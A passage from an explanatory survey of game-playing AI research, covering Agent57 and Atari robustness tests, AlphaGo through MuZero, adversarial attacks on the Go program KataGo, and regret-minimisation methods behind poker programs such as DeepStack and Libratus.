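Improved versions of DQN soon scored many times the human level on most games but learned nothing on a few. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) groups the difficult games by which of two problems they pose. In Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye, a player may need hundreds of correct actions before earning the first point, so a program that presses random buttons has nothing to learn from. In Skiing, each missed gate adds a five-second penalty, but the reward arrives only at the end of the run, so the program has to work out which of its earlier actions caused the delay.

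Average scores hid these failures. MuZero, a later DeepMind system that plans ahead, did no better than random play in Venture. It still had a higher average than Agent57, helped by a score of 27,469 per cent of human level in Beam Rider. A program could not offset such a failure with a high score in Skiing, where perfect play earns only about 108 per cent on the same scale. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues therefore counted any score above 100 per cent as 100. By that measure MuZero averaged 90, while Agent57 averaged 100 because it beat the human baseline in all 57 games of what was by then the standard set.

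Agent57 received an extra reward for reaching screens unlike those it had seen before, both in the current game and over its whole training. This reward keeps a program exploring when the score does not change, but too much of it is harmful. In a small test, a program had to find a coin in an empty room, and taking the coin ended the game. A program rewarded mainly for novelty earned the most reward by avoiding the coin and visiting every other square. Agent57 used one network to estimate future points and another to estimate future novelty, so that neither estimate interfered with the other.

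Agent57 also trained 32 policies, which differed in how much weight they gave to novelty and to distant rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.004 per cent of its value, while with 0.9999 it keeps about 90 per cent. An earlier DeepMind program could beat the human score in Skiing with the higher discount factor, but was unstable in other games with it. Before each game, Agent57 chose among its policies according to their recent scores, so a person did not have to make that choice. It quickly settled on a policy with a high discount factor for Skiing, and in several other games it explored first and moved to higher discount factors later.

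Agent57 needed an enormous amount of practice. It passed the human baseline on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion for Skiing, or about 41 years of play at normal speed. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues changed the network and the way it learned, and their agent passed the baseline on every game within 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play. A separate benchmark allows only 400,000 frames, a little under two hours of play. Kapturowski and colleagues warned that such a low limit encourages researchers to focus on games where the first points are easy to find.

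Passing all 57 baselines still differed from the goal Bellemare and colleagues had proposed. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) credited the benchmark with encouraging more general programs, but also found that researchers were using it in different ways and needed common rules for testing. By 2020 researchers had spent years improving their methods on much the same games, and Agent57's developers measured the effect of each new component on ten of the hardest. Agent57's success shows that one method can learn 57 very different games. It is weaker evidence that the method could learn a 58th, and no evidence that a trained network could cope with a small change to the game it had learned.

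### What happened when researchers changed the games

In 2018, one group found that DQN did badly on harder versions of its training games, and another tested sudden changes of background. In both cases, people might have struggled with the harder game too. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues mostly made the games easier instead.

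HackAtari changes values in the console's memory while a game is running, because its developers did not have the games' source code. In Pong, for example, it uses the ball's horizontal speed, which is stored in memory, to tell when the ball is heading for the learning program. During that time it keeps resetting the opponent's paddle to its previous height, so the paddle stands still. This should make no difference to a player who watches the ball, but a 2024 study had found that programs learned to locate the ball from the opponent's paddle, which follows it up and down in ordinary Pong. Pictures of which parts of the screen influenced the network had not revealed this, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles.

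HackAtari offers more than 224 variations of 33 games. Blüml and colleagues tested 32 variations of 17 games on six learning algorithms that work from pixels: DQN, three of its descendants (C51, M-DQN and i-DQN), PPO, which adjusts a policy directly, and IMPALA, which learns from many copies of a game at once and uses a more complex network. They also tested several programs that receive a list of objects instead of raw pixels. Nearly all of the programs had practised for 200 million frames on the original game, and none received any practice on the variations. These are typical scores for PPO and IMPALA:

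| Change to the game | PPO, before and after | IMPALA, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still as the ball approaches the program | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stop | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Breakout: all bricks turn red | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
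| StarGunner: flying enemies stay still | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

Perhaps the strangest result came from Freeway, in which the player steers a chicken across a busy road. PPO's score fell by about three quarters when the traffic was stopped, even though this made the task trivial. In Kangaroo, the player guides a mother kangaroo up to her young while monkeys attack her. Punching the monkeys also earns points, and Blüml and colleagues note that programs learned to put fighting ahead of the rescue. With the monkeys removed, the programs scored almost nothing, although the way to the young kangaroo was clear.

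To check that the variations were easy, the team recruited 128 people online (the paper elsewhere gives 134) and assigned each one of 15 games. The participants practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 while the researchers recorded their scores, and then played one variation for 15 minutes. Average scores rose in 13 of the games, 11 of them sharply. They fell slightly in BankHeist, where the variation adds police cars that chase the player, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze. It is hard to call either change a simplification, but the programs' scores fell more than people's did in both games.

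The comparison somewhat favours the human players. They were mostly beginners, so removing an enemy helped them more than it could help a program that could already avoid it. They could also learn during their 15 minutes with the new version, while the programs' weights were fixed. These differences could explain why the programs failed to improve, but they hardly explain why the score of a program that was excellent at Kangaroo or Breakout fell to almost nothing.

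IMPALA was a partial exception. Its average across the variations stayed above the human expert level, even though it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games in the human study. A program that starts at several times the human level can lose half its score and still be ahead. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's way of collecting experience and its smoother updates made it more robust, but they did not test these explanations separately. Changes of colour hardly affected the programs that received lists of objects, and one type lost only about 20 per cent overall. Most of these programs still did badly when the behaviour of the game changed.

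So a program could score above the human baseline without learning what a person would learn from the same game. Training rewarded any actions that worked in the original version, including following the opponent's paddle.

### One network for many games

A network that learned many games at once might be less able to rely on such shortcuts, and might learn something that would help it with a new game. Two projects tested this in 2022, both starting with recordings of play by programs that had each learned a single game.

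In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) used 4.1 billion recorded steps from DQN's training on 41 games, ranging from clumsy early attempts to skilled play. They trained a *transformer*, the kind of network behind modern language models, to predict the future score and the next action from the last few frames. During play, the network first selected a future score that was high but plausible, then an action that fitted it, because copying the recorded mixture of good and bad play would give mediocre results. With one set of weights, it reached 126 per cent of human level, averaged over the middle half of the results, compared with 101 per cent for the recordings. Separate networks for each game did better, while a single network that learned all the games by trial and error did considerably worse.

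To test whether training on the 41 games helped with others, Lee and colleagues gave the network a small amount of recorded play from five new games: Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Space Invaders and StarGunner. It learned them better than a program trained on the same recordings with no earlier training. In the fairest comparison, a different learning method also did better with the earlier training than without it. The researchers chose the five games to represent familiar types, such as maze and shooting games, so the network had probably been trained on similar ones.

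*A Generalist Agent* (2022) describes Gato, a single DeepMind network for games, robotics and language. Gato learned from recordings of 604 tasks, as well as from text and captioned images. It matched or beat the average human score on 23 Atari games, while a version trained only on Atari games beat human scores on 44. DeepMind also tested whether Gato could learn Boxing, an Atari game left out of its training, from a few demonstrations. A network that started with random weights seemed to learn the game better than any of the pretrained ones, including one trained only on other Atari games. The developers guessed that Boxing looks too different from everything else in the training data for the earlier training to help.

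Gato's earlier training helped it control a real robot arm. After training on 500 demonstrations of stacking a blue block on a green one, Gato succeeded 60 per cent of the time, against 0.5 per cent for a network trained only on those demonstrations. But that earlier training had included thousands of recordings of robots stacking red blocks on blue ones, so this result does not show that training on Atari games was useful for robotics.

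Together these results suggest that training on some games can speed up learning on similar ones, but not reliably. Sharing a network also didn't save the original work, because researchers first had to train a specialist for each game. Research on the approach has continued. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025), for example, concerns the future score used as such a network's target.

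### Using the games to find a better learning rule

People designed DQN's update rule. In 2025, researchers on a project called DiscoRL used Atari games to have a computer search for a better one. Many programs learn games using a trial version of the rule, and an outer learning process then adjusts the rule so that programs using it will score higher. According to *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), one of the resulting rules matched or beat those designed by people on Atari and on two newer game benchmarks, Procgen and Crafter. This is a more ambitious kind of transfer than DQN's because no person wrote the learning rule that carries over from game to game.

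According to *GREMLIN* (2026), the best version of DiscoRL's Atari-trained rule took about 600 million steps of experience per game to find, or 34.2 billion over all 57. People also still supplied the games and their scoring, which GREMLIN tries to do without by training its own rule in randomly generated environments. It used about 225 million steps, but its programs had an easier job because they received short lists of numbers instead of images.

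## Go, and the move to one method for several games

Encouraged by its Atari results, DeepMind turned to Go. According to Fast Company, Hassabis had been thinking about a Go program for about 20 years, and had discussed it as a student at Cambridge with David Silver, who later led the AlphaGo project. Go's difficulty was much of its appeal to Hassabis, who called it "the Mount Everest of game AI".

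Go's rules are short. Players surround territory and can capture a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

### Why the chess approach failed

A Go player has about 250 legal moves in each position, and a game lasts about 150 moves. That makes roughly 10<sup>360</sup> possible games, compared with Shannon's estimate of 10<sup>120</sup> for chess. The bigger obstacle was that nobody could write a good enough formula for scoring Go positions. Counting pieces helps a lot in judging a chess position, but all Go stones are alike, and a stone's worth can depend on others on the far side of the board. *Learning to Play* (2026) states that no scientist found rules of thumb for Go that worked.

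Go programmers found a way to judge positions without a formula. In a *rollout*, the program plays a game out to the end with quick, partly random moves and records who won. The average result of many rollouts gives a rough value for the starting position. Rollouts alone produced weak amateur play. *Monte Carlo tree search*, which dates from 2006, improved on this by building a tree of moves and running more rollouts through the moves that had done best so far. In 2008 MoGo, a program Silver had helped write, beat a professional who had given it a head start of extra stones. By 2015 the best programs played like strong amateurs.

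### AlphaGo's networks

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, added neural networks to this kind of search. They first trained a policy network to predict the human player's move in 30 million positions from games on an online Go server. On positions it had not seen, the network's first choice matched the human move 57 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the best earlier work. They also trained a much cruder policy for rollouts. It matched only 24 per cent of human moves, but took two millionths of a second to choose a move, while the full network took three thousandths of a second.

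Training a network to predict human moves does not necessarily train it to win. The team therefore made a copy of the policy network and had it play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Training made the moves it had played more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. The improved network beat the original in more than 80 per cent of games. Without looking ahead, it also won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations for each move.

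The last network estimated the value of a position. When the team trained it on complete human games, it memorised their results, because consecutive positions differ by a single stone and share the same result. Its average squared error was 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. The team then had the improved policy play 30 million games against itself and trained the network on one position from each. This made the two errors almost equal, at 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

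### How the search chooses a move

AlphaGo's search runs thousands of simulations from the current position. At each position s inside the tree, a simulation follows the move a with the highest total of

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √(Σ<sub>b</sub> N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average result of earlier simulations that tried the move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations that have tried it, and the sum is the total of N over all moves from that position. The second part of the formula is a bonus for moves that the policy network favours but the search has rarely tried. The constant c scales this bonus, so a larger c makes the search explore more.

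In a made-up example, a position has two legal moves, c is 1, and the search has made 64 visits, so the square root of the visit count is 8.

| Move | P | Visits | Average result Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 49 | 0.50 | 0.6 × 8 / 50 = 0.096 | 0.596 |
| B | 0.4 | 15 | 0.42 | 0.4 × 8 / 16 = 0.200 | 0.620 |

The next simulation plays B, even though A has the higher average. If the result is bad, say −0.22, B's average drops to 0.38 and its bonus to 0.19. B's total is then 0.57, below A's 0.60, so the following simulation returns to A.

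When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, AlphaGo scores the position with both the value network and a rollout. It averages the two scores and uses the result to update Q for every move on the path. The version that used both methods played much better than those that used only one, and won at least 95 per cent of its games against the other versions. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

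In the first AlphaGo, the self-trained policy was a stronger player than the one trained to imitate people, but it was worse at guiding the search. Silver and colleagues guessed that this was because people consider a range of promising moves, while self-play had trained the network to concentrate on a single best one. Games played by the self-trained policy were better for training the value network, so the program depended on both human games and self-play.

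Running on one machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 a larger version beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none. In that match it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had in its chess match against Kasparov.

### The match against Lee Sedol

For AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, DeepMind used bigger networks and more training, and ran the program on 48 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. AlphaGo won four games and lost one in Seoul in March 2016. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to professional commentators, but the stone proved useful about a hundred moves later. Lee's most admired move, the 78th of the fourth game, helped him win his only game of the match. Canaan and colleagues note that AlphaGo had rated both moves as extremely unlikely for a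 human player.

AlphaGo's policy network had learned from human games, so it would have steered the search away from move 37. The search must have kept returning to the move because the simulations that tried it went well. Five games are too few to measure how much stronger AlphaGo was than Lee, but a later version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017.

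### What each successor did without

Over the next three years DeepMind kept removing things that people had supplied.

| Program | No longer needed | Still supplied | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games, hand-made features, rollouts | Rules, board layout, symmetries of the Go board | Beat the Lee Sedol version 100–0 and AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Go symmetries, most tuning for each game | Rules, board layout, typical number of legal moves | Chess: 28 wins and 72 draws against Stockfish. Shogi: 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo. Go: 60–40 against AlphaGo Zero after three days' training |
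| MuZero (2019) | Rules inside the search | Legal moves in the current position, the game itself to practise on | Matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly beat it at Go. Median of 2,041 per cent of human level on 57 Atari games |

**AlphaGo Zero.** Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started from a network with random weights. This single network produced both the move probabilities p and the value v. During self-play, the program ran a search before every move, and the search usually found better moves than the network would have chosen alone. The network then learned to imitate the search. Training reduced the quantity

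l = (z − v)² − Σ<sub>a</sub> π<sub>a</sub> log p<sub>a</sub> + k‖θ‖²

where z is the result of the game, π<sub>a</sub> is the share of the search's visits that went to move a, and the last term keeps the network's weights θ small. In the example above, suppose the search finished with 120 visits to A and 40 to B. Training would then push the network's probabilities from 0.6 and 0.4 towards 0.75 and 0.25. The next search starts from those better probabilities, which in turn gives the network a better target.

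A new network had to win more than 55 per cent of 400 games against the current best before it could generate the training games. Play improved steadily, without the forgetting that had troubled earlier self-play programs. After about 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero had overtaken the version that beat Lee. It rediscovered standard corner sequences, but later more often played some that were new to professionals. It was surprisingly slow to learn ladders, long chains of captures that human beginners pick up almost at once.

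The 100–0 result exaggerates the benefit of dropping human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. In separate tests, a newer design and the merging of policy and value each added about 600 points of Elo, a rating scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it used the same design and learning algorithm. It started from human games and hand-made features, and still lost 89 of 100 games. The team also trained one of the new networks purely on human moves. This network was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day.

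Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the value of the position, and AlphaGo Zero used this to get eight training positions from each one. Chess has no such symmetry, since pawns move only forwards, and it also allows draws. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which didn't use symmetry, predicted the average result instead of the chance of winning, and used nearly the same settings for Go, chess and shogi.

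AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, then one of the best chess programs, examined 70 million. Earlier programmers had struggled to combine neural networks with the alpha-beta search that chess programs use. Silver and colleagues suggest this was because a network sometimes badly misjudges a position, and alpha-beta search, which looks for the single best line, can base its move on the worst misjudgement. AlphaZero used Monte Carlo tree search, which averages over many positions, so the errors tend to cancel.

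DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero for each game. Training took nine hours and 44 million games for chess, 12 hours and 24 million games for shogi, and 34 hours and 21 million games for Go. The training times were this short only because 5,000 TPUs were playing the games. "Learning to Play" credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a method could be both general and strong.

**MuZero.** AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to work out what each move would lead to. This is no help where nobody can write the rules down, as in most real-world problems. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, had the program learn a substitute. One function turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, s<sup>0</sup>. A second takes the current list and a possible action, and produces a predicted reward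 and a new list:

r<sup>k</sup>, s<sup>k</sup> = g(s<sup>k−1</sup>, a<sup>k</sup>)

A third network estimates the policy and value from each list. The search works entirely on these lists. Training only requires the predicted rewards, values and policies to be right over the next five steps, so the lists don't have to describe a real position or even contain enough information to redraw the board.

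In Go, MuZero kept playing better as its search time increased to up to a hundred times that used in training, so its learned model was still useful in much longer searches. On Atari games, longer searches helped only a little, and the gains stopped at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the model was less accurate for those games.

MuZero searched without being given the rules of the game, but it learned by playing millions of games in software that enforced the rules, reported the result and listed the legal moves in the current position. The claim that it played "without any knowledge of the game rules" therefore needs some qualification. MuZero also trained from scratch for each game, and its developers did not apply it to games with hidden information, such as poker.

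### Marcus's objection

In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that AlphaGo Zero had a lot built in, though DeepMind had described it as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. Programmers had supplied the tree search, the rules and the layout of the board. They had also used *convolutional* networks, which suit Go particularly well because they look for the same local patterns everywhere on the board. Marcus pointed out that DeepMind's earlier Atari program had started with less, since it had no rules and no tree search.

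Marcus also argued that people are much more flexible than AlphaZero. Someone who knows Go can play on a smaller board, try to lose, or say whether a position is symmetrical. AlphaZero would probably have needed retraining even for a different board size, and there was no evidence that learning one game helped it with another.

There was little disagreement about the facts. The AlphaGo Zero paper lists most of the same built-in knowledge and says that people would have to replace it for another game. The argument was about what the result meant, and one of DeepMind's own measurements supports Marcus. AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search, about the level of the version that beat Fan Hui, and 5,185 with search. So a large part of its playing strength came from a search procedure that people had designed.

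MuZero countered part of the objection the following year. Marcus had predicted that handling both Atari and board games would take more built-in machinery than either alone. MuZero handled both with one algorithm and less built-in knowledge of the rules than AlphaZero. But it kept the tree search and the convolutional networks, and it did not address transfer between games. Marcus still looks right in his narrower conclusion that success at two-player games with full information and no chance shows that the method suits other games of that kind, but shows less about less similar tasks.

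### How an amateur strategy beat a superhuman program

A program that beats every human player can still have serious weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned mostly by AlphaZero's method and was then the strongest available to the public. These attackers played only legal moves. During training they could query KataGo's network on any position, but had no access to its weights.

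The first attacker exploited a technicality by getting KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead under the strict computer scoring rules, though a human would have judged KataGo to be winning. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search. After a simple fix prevented KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the repaired version, using about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker led KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. For most of the game KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, often until one move before the capture.

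| KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| None (repaired version) | 100% of 1,048 games |
| 4,096 (repaired version) | 95.7% of 1,052 games |
| 1 million (original version) | 82% of 50 games |
| 10 million (original version) | 72% of 50 games |

More search helped KataGo, but not nearly enough to be a practical defence. KataGo is already much stronger than any human with 4,096 simulations per move, and ten million would take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

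The attacking program played Go poorly and lost to amateurs. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied its games and learned to use the same trick without a computer. He won more than 90 per cent of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo program, and even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage should beat practically anyone. People also used the trick to beat several other leading programs.

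KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker soon won almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 per cent of games against the new KataGo at 4,096 simulations, and 17.5 per cent of 40 games at 100,000. The developers added more examples of attacks to the training, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports another version of the attacker that won 56 per cent of games at 65,536 simulations. These later attacks were harder to find and won less often than the first, so the defence helped, but it protected KataGo much better against attacks it had trained on than against new ones.

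Millions of games of self-play had not revealed the problem because a program playing itself meets only the positions that it and its opponent tend to reach. If neither player tries to build and surround a large ring, neither learns how to defend one. This is a limit of the autocurriculum that Leibo and colleagues described, since the opponent may share the learner's blind spots. "Superhuman" accurately describes KataGo's results against ordinary opponents, including the world's best, but it does not mean that KataGo understood Go in every way that a competent amateur does.

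Wang and colleagues did not assume that every game-playing program has a weakness this bad, and noted that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. But their results undermine the hope that a program becomes reliable simply by becoming very strong.

### What came from AlphaGo

Ten years after the match, Hassabis (2026) credited AlphaGo with helping to bring about much of DeepMind's later work in science and mathematics. His essay, *From games to biology and beyond*, groups together systems that use AlphaGo's algorithms, systems that resemble it more loosely, and systems that benefited mainly from the confidence it gave researchers.

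AlphaProof has the best claim to be a direct descendant of AlphaZero. It writes mathematical proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, and Hassabis says that it combines language models with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning and search. Thomas Hubert, one of AlphaZero's main developers, helped to lead the project. AlphaZero's method suits proofs because each step is like a move, there are many possible steps to choose from, and the proof checker determines whether the program has succeeded, as the rules determine who wins a game of Go. Together with a geometry program, AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. But it needed a language model, which AlphaZero did not have, so not all of its success can be credited to AlphaZero's method.

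AlphaEvolve, which looks for better computer programs, is less closely related to AlphaGo. Language models suggest changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the system builds on the better ones. Hassabis compares this search through possible code to AlphaGo's search for a move, and calls AlphaEvolve's discovery of a new way to multiply matrices its own move 37. Both systems search a huge number of possibilities with help from a neural network and an automatic score. But AlphaEvolve's procedure is closer to breeding than to AlphaGo's tree search, and evolutionary programs are much older than AlphaGo.

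The claim about Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, is harder to test. Hassabis writes that its Deep Think mode reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad with "an approach inspired by AlphaGo", and that the latest Gemini models use "some of the techniques" from AlphaGo and AlphaZero. He does not name them. They might include reinforcement learning, or exploring several lines of reasoning before answering, but neither idea began with AlphaGo. DeepMind's researchers are well placed to know what inspired them, and the influence may be real, but on this evidence nobody outside the company could say how much worse Gemini would be without it.

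AlphaFold is the most famous item on the list and has the weakest link to AlphaGo's algorithm. AlphaFold 2 learned to predict protein structures by training on ones that laboratories had already determined. It used neither self-play nor Monte Carlo tree search. Hassabis mostly presents the connection as one of confidence, writing that the win in Seoul convinced him the technology was ready for science. He then says that DeepMind applied AlphaGo's approach to "many other areas", which could lead readers to think AlphaFold used it too.

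Some of the same people worked on both AlphaGo and AlphaFold. Hassabis helped to manage AlphaGo and led AlphaFold with John Jumper, and Silver was also an author of the AlphaFold 2 paper. Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis, was not an author of the AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero or MuZero papers. Money is a less convincing link, at least for the laboratory's basic funding, because Google already owned DeepMind. AlphaGo's win may have made it easier to get support for AlphaFold, but the essay gives no evidence of this.

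Hassabis's list also leaves out Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programmers outside DeepMind developed ten years before AlphaGo beat Lee. According to the 2016 paper by Silver and colleagues, the method had already led to advances in scheduling, planning and other problems that involve choosing among many combinations by the time of that match.

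## Poker and Stratego: games with hidden information

AlphaZero's method assumes that each position has a value, which a network can learn and a search can use. This assumption fails in poker, because the value of a hand depends on how the opponent plays and what they believe.

A three-card game shows why a position in poker may have no single value. Two players each put in one chip and receive one card from an ace, a king and a queen, and the higher card wins. Suppose one player has the king, and the opponent, who always bets with the ace, bets another chip. Folding loses 1 chip. Calling wins 2 chips against the queen and loses 2 against the ace. If the opponent never bluffs with the queen, calling always loses 2, so the player should fold. If the opponent always bluffs, calling breaks even on average, so the player should call. If the opponent bluffs with the queen a third of the time,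 three out of four bets come from an ace, and calling loses 1 chip on average, the same as folding. The player sees the same card and the same chips in all three cases, but the average result of calling depends on how often the opponent bluffs.

A program also cannot work out the rest of a hand separately from what came before. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) shows this with a game called Coin Toss. Only player 1 sees how a coin lands. Player 1 can sell the coin, which earns 50 cents for heads and costs 50 cents for tails, or play on and let player 2 guess. A correct guess costs player 1 a dollar, and a wrong one earns player 1 a dollar. Player 2 does best by guessing heads 25 per cent of the time. Playing on is then worth 50 cents with heads and minus 50 cents with tails, the same as selling, so player 1 averages zero whatever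 they do. If the two sale prices are swapped, player 2 should guess heads 75 per cent of the time. The guessing part of the game is the same, but player 2's best strategy depends on the price of a sale that player 1 has already turned down.

### Equilibrium and regret

Poker researchers therefore looked for good strategies for the whole game. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average if the rules favour neither side. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to play each move with probability one third. A strategy's *exploitability* is how much worse it does on average than an equilibrium strategy when each faces the opponent best suited to beat it.

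A program can approach an equilibrium by *regret matching*. After each round, it works out how much better or worse each move would have done than the one it played, and adds the difference to that move's running total, or regret. In the next round it chooses among the moves with positive totals, in proportion to those totals:

R<sub>T</sub>(a) = Σ<sub>t=1…T</sub> [u(a, b<sub>t</sub>) − u(a<sub>t</sub>, b<sub>t</sub>)]

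p<sub>T+1</sub>(a) = max(R<sub>T</sub>(a), 0) / Σ<sub>a′</sub> max(R<sub>T</sub>(a′), 0)

Here a<sub>t</sub> and b<sub>t</sub> are the moves that the program and its opponent played in round t, and u is the program's payoff: 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. If no total is positive, the program picks a move at random. Four made-up rounds might go like this, with the numbers in the last three columns in the order rock, paper, scissors:

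| Round | Program | Opponent | Payoff | Regret added | Totals | Chances next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | paper | −1 | 0, +1, +2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| 2 | scissors | rock | −1 | +1, +2, 0 | 1, 3, 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |
| 3 | paper | rock | +1 | −1, 0, −2 | 0, 3, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 4 | paper | scissors | −1 | +2, 0, +1 | 2, 3, 1 | 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 |

In round 1, paper would have tied, one point better than losing, and scissors would have won, two points better. After round 3 the program is certain to play paper, so its strategy at any one moment can be terrible. But if both players keep using this rule, each player's average strategy over all the rounds approaches one third for each move, even though the players may still chase each other in circles, as Leibo and colleagues described.

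*Counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR) keeps regrets like these for every decision in a longer game. The player cannot see the opponent's cards, so each set of regrets has to cover every hand the opponent might hold. CFR weights each hand by how likely chance and the opponent's strategy are to produce that hand and lead to this decision. The regret is called "counterfactual" because the weight leaves out the probability of the player's own earlier choices, as if the player had been trying to reach this decision.

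Suppose that, early in training on the three-card game, the opponent bluffs with every queen and the player with the king calls half the time. Calling is worth ½ × (−2) + ½ × 2 = 0, folding is worth −1, and the current mixture is worth −0.5. The regret for calling rises by 0.5 and the regret for folding falls by 0.5, so the player calls more often. Bluffing then earns less, which shifts the opponent's regrets towards bluffing less often. In two-player games of this kind, the players' average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium.

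### DeepStack and Libratus

In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards and shares five public ones, which appear in stages between four rounds of betting. With two players and fixed bet sizes, the game has about 10<sup>13</sup> decision points, and by 2015 researchers at the University of Alberta had essentially solved it with CFR. The no-limit version allows bets of almost any size and has about 10<sup>161</sup> decision points, so programs used an *abstraction*, a smaller game that allows only a few bet sizes and treats similar hands as the same.

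Abstraction-based poker programs played badly. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) measures results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, the big blind being the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. Professionals consider a win rate of 50 sizeable, and in 2015 the program Claudico lost to professionals by 91. A simple procedure for finding weaknesses could beat four other abstraction-based programs by more than 3,000, whereas a player who folded every hand would lose only 750.

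DeepStack, from Alberta and two universities in Prague, computed its strategy during play instead of storing one for the whole game. Each time it had to act, it ran CFR from the actual cards and bets, usually to the end of the current betting round. It tracked how likely it was to hold each possible hand, given its play so far, and kept a limit on how much the opponent could expect to win with each possible hand. Any new strategy had to respect these limits. Because the limits account for the opponent's earlier options, they avoid the difficulty in Coin Toss.

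At the end of the round, a neural network estimated the value of every hand that either player might hold, given the public cards, the size of the pot and the probabilities of each player's possible hands. It did the same job as AlphaGo's value network, but with the players' beliefs as part of the position. DeepStack learned without any human games. Its developers generated 10 million random situations, solved them with over 175 years of processor time, and trained the network on the answers. They also chose which bet sizes DeepStack would consider. DeepStack averaged three seconds per action on a single graphics card, while its human opponents averaged 15.

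In late 2016 DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won by an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Luck affects poker results so much that even the 80,000 hands of the Claudico match may have been too few to show which side was better. Moravčík and colleagues therefore estimated how much each deal had helped one side or the other and subtracted it, which gave a win rate of 486 with a much smaller margin of error. Only 11 players finished the requested 3,000 hands. DeepStack beat these 11 by an average of 394, and it beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. Only the top three players won prizes, which may have encouraged some of the others to gamble.

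In January 2017, Libratus played four top poker specialists and, according to *PokerGPT* (2024), beat them over 120,000 hands. It won by an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University had used CFR on a simplified version of the game to prepare a *blueprint*, a rough strategy for the whole game. From the third betting round onwards, Libratus replaced the blueprint by solving a more detailed version of the rest of the hand.

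Such a search can go wrong if it assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint up to that point. Suppose a blueprint for Coin Toss has player 1 play on 75 per cent of the time with heads and 50 per cent of the time with tails. When player 2 has to guess, the coin will then be heads 60 per cent of the time, and a search that relies on this figure will always guess heads. Player 1 can respond by playing on only with tails, and win a dollar each time. The safe methods that Brown and Sandholm describe add an imaginary option for the opponent to refuse to continue and collect what their hand would have earned against the blueprint. This ensures that the new strategy is no easier to exploit than the blueprint.

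### Pluribus and six-player poker

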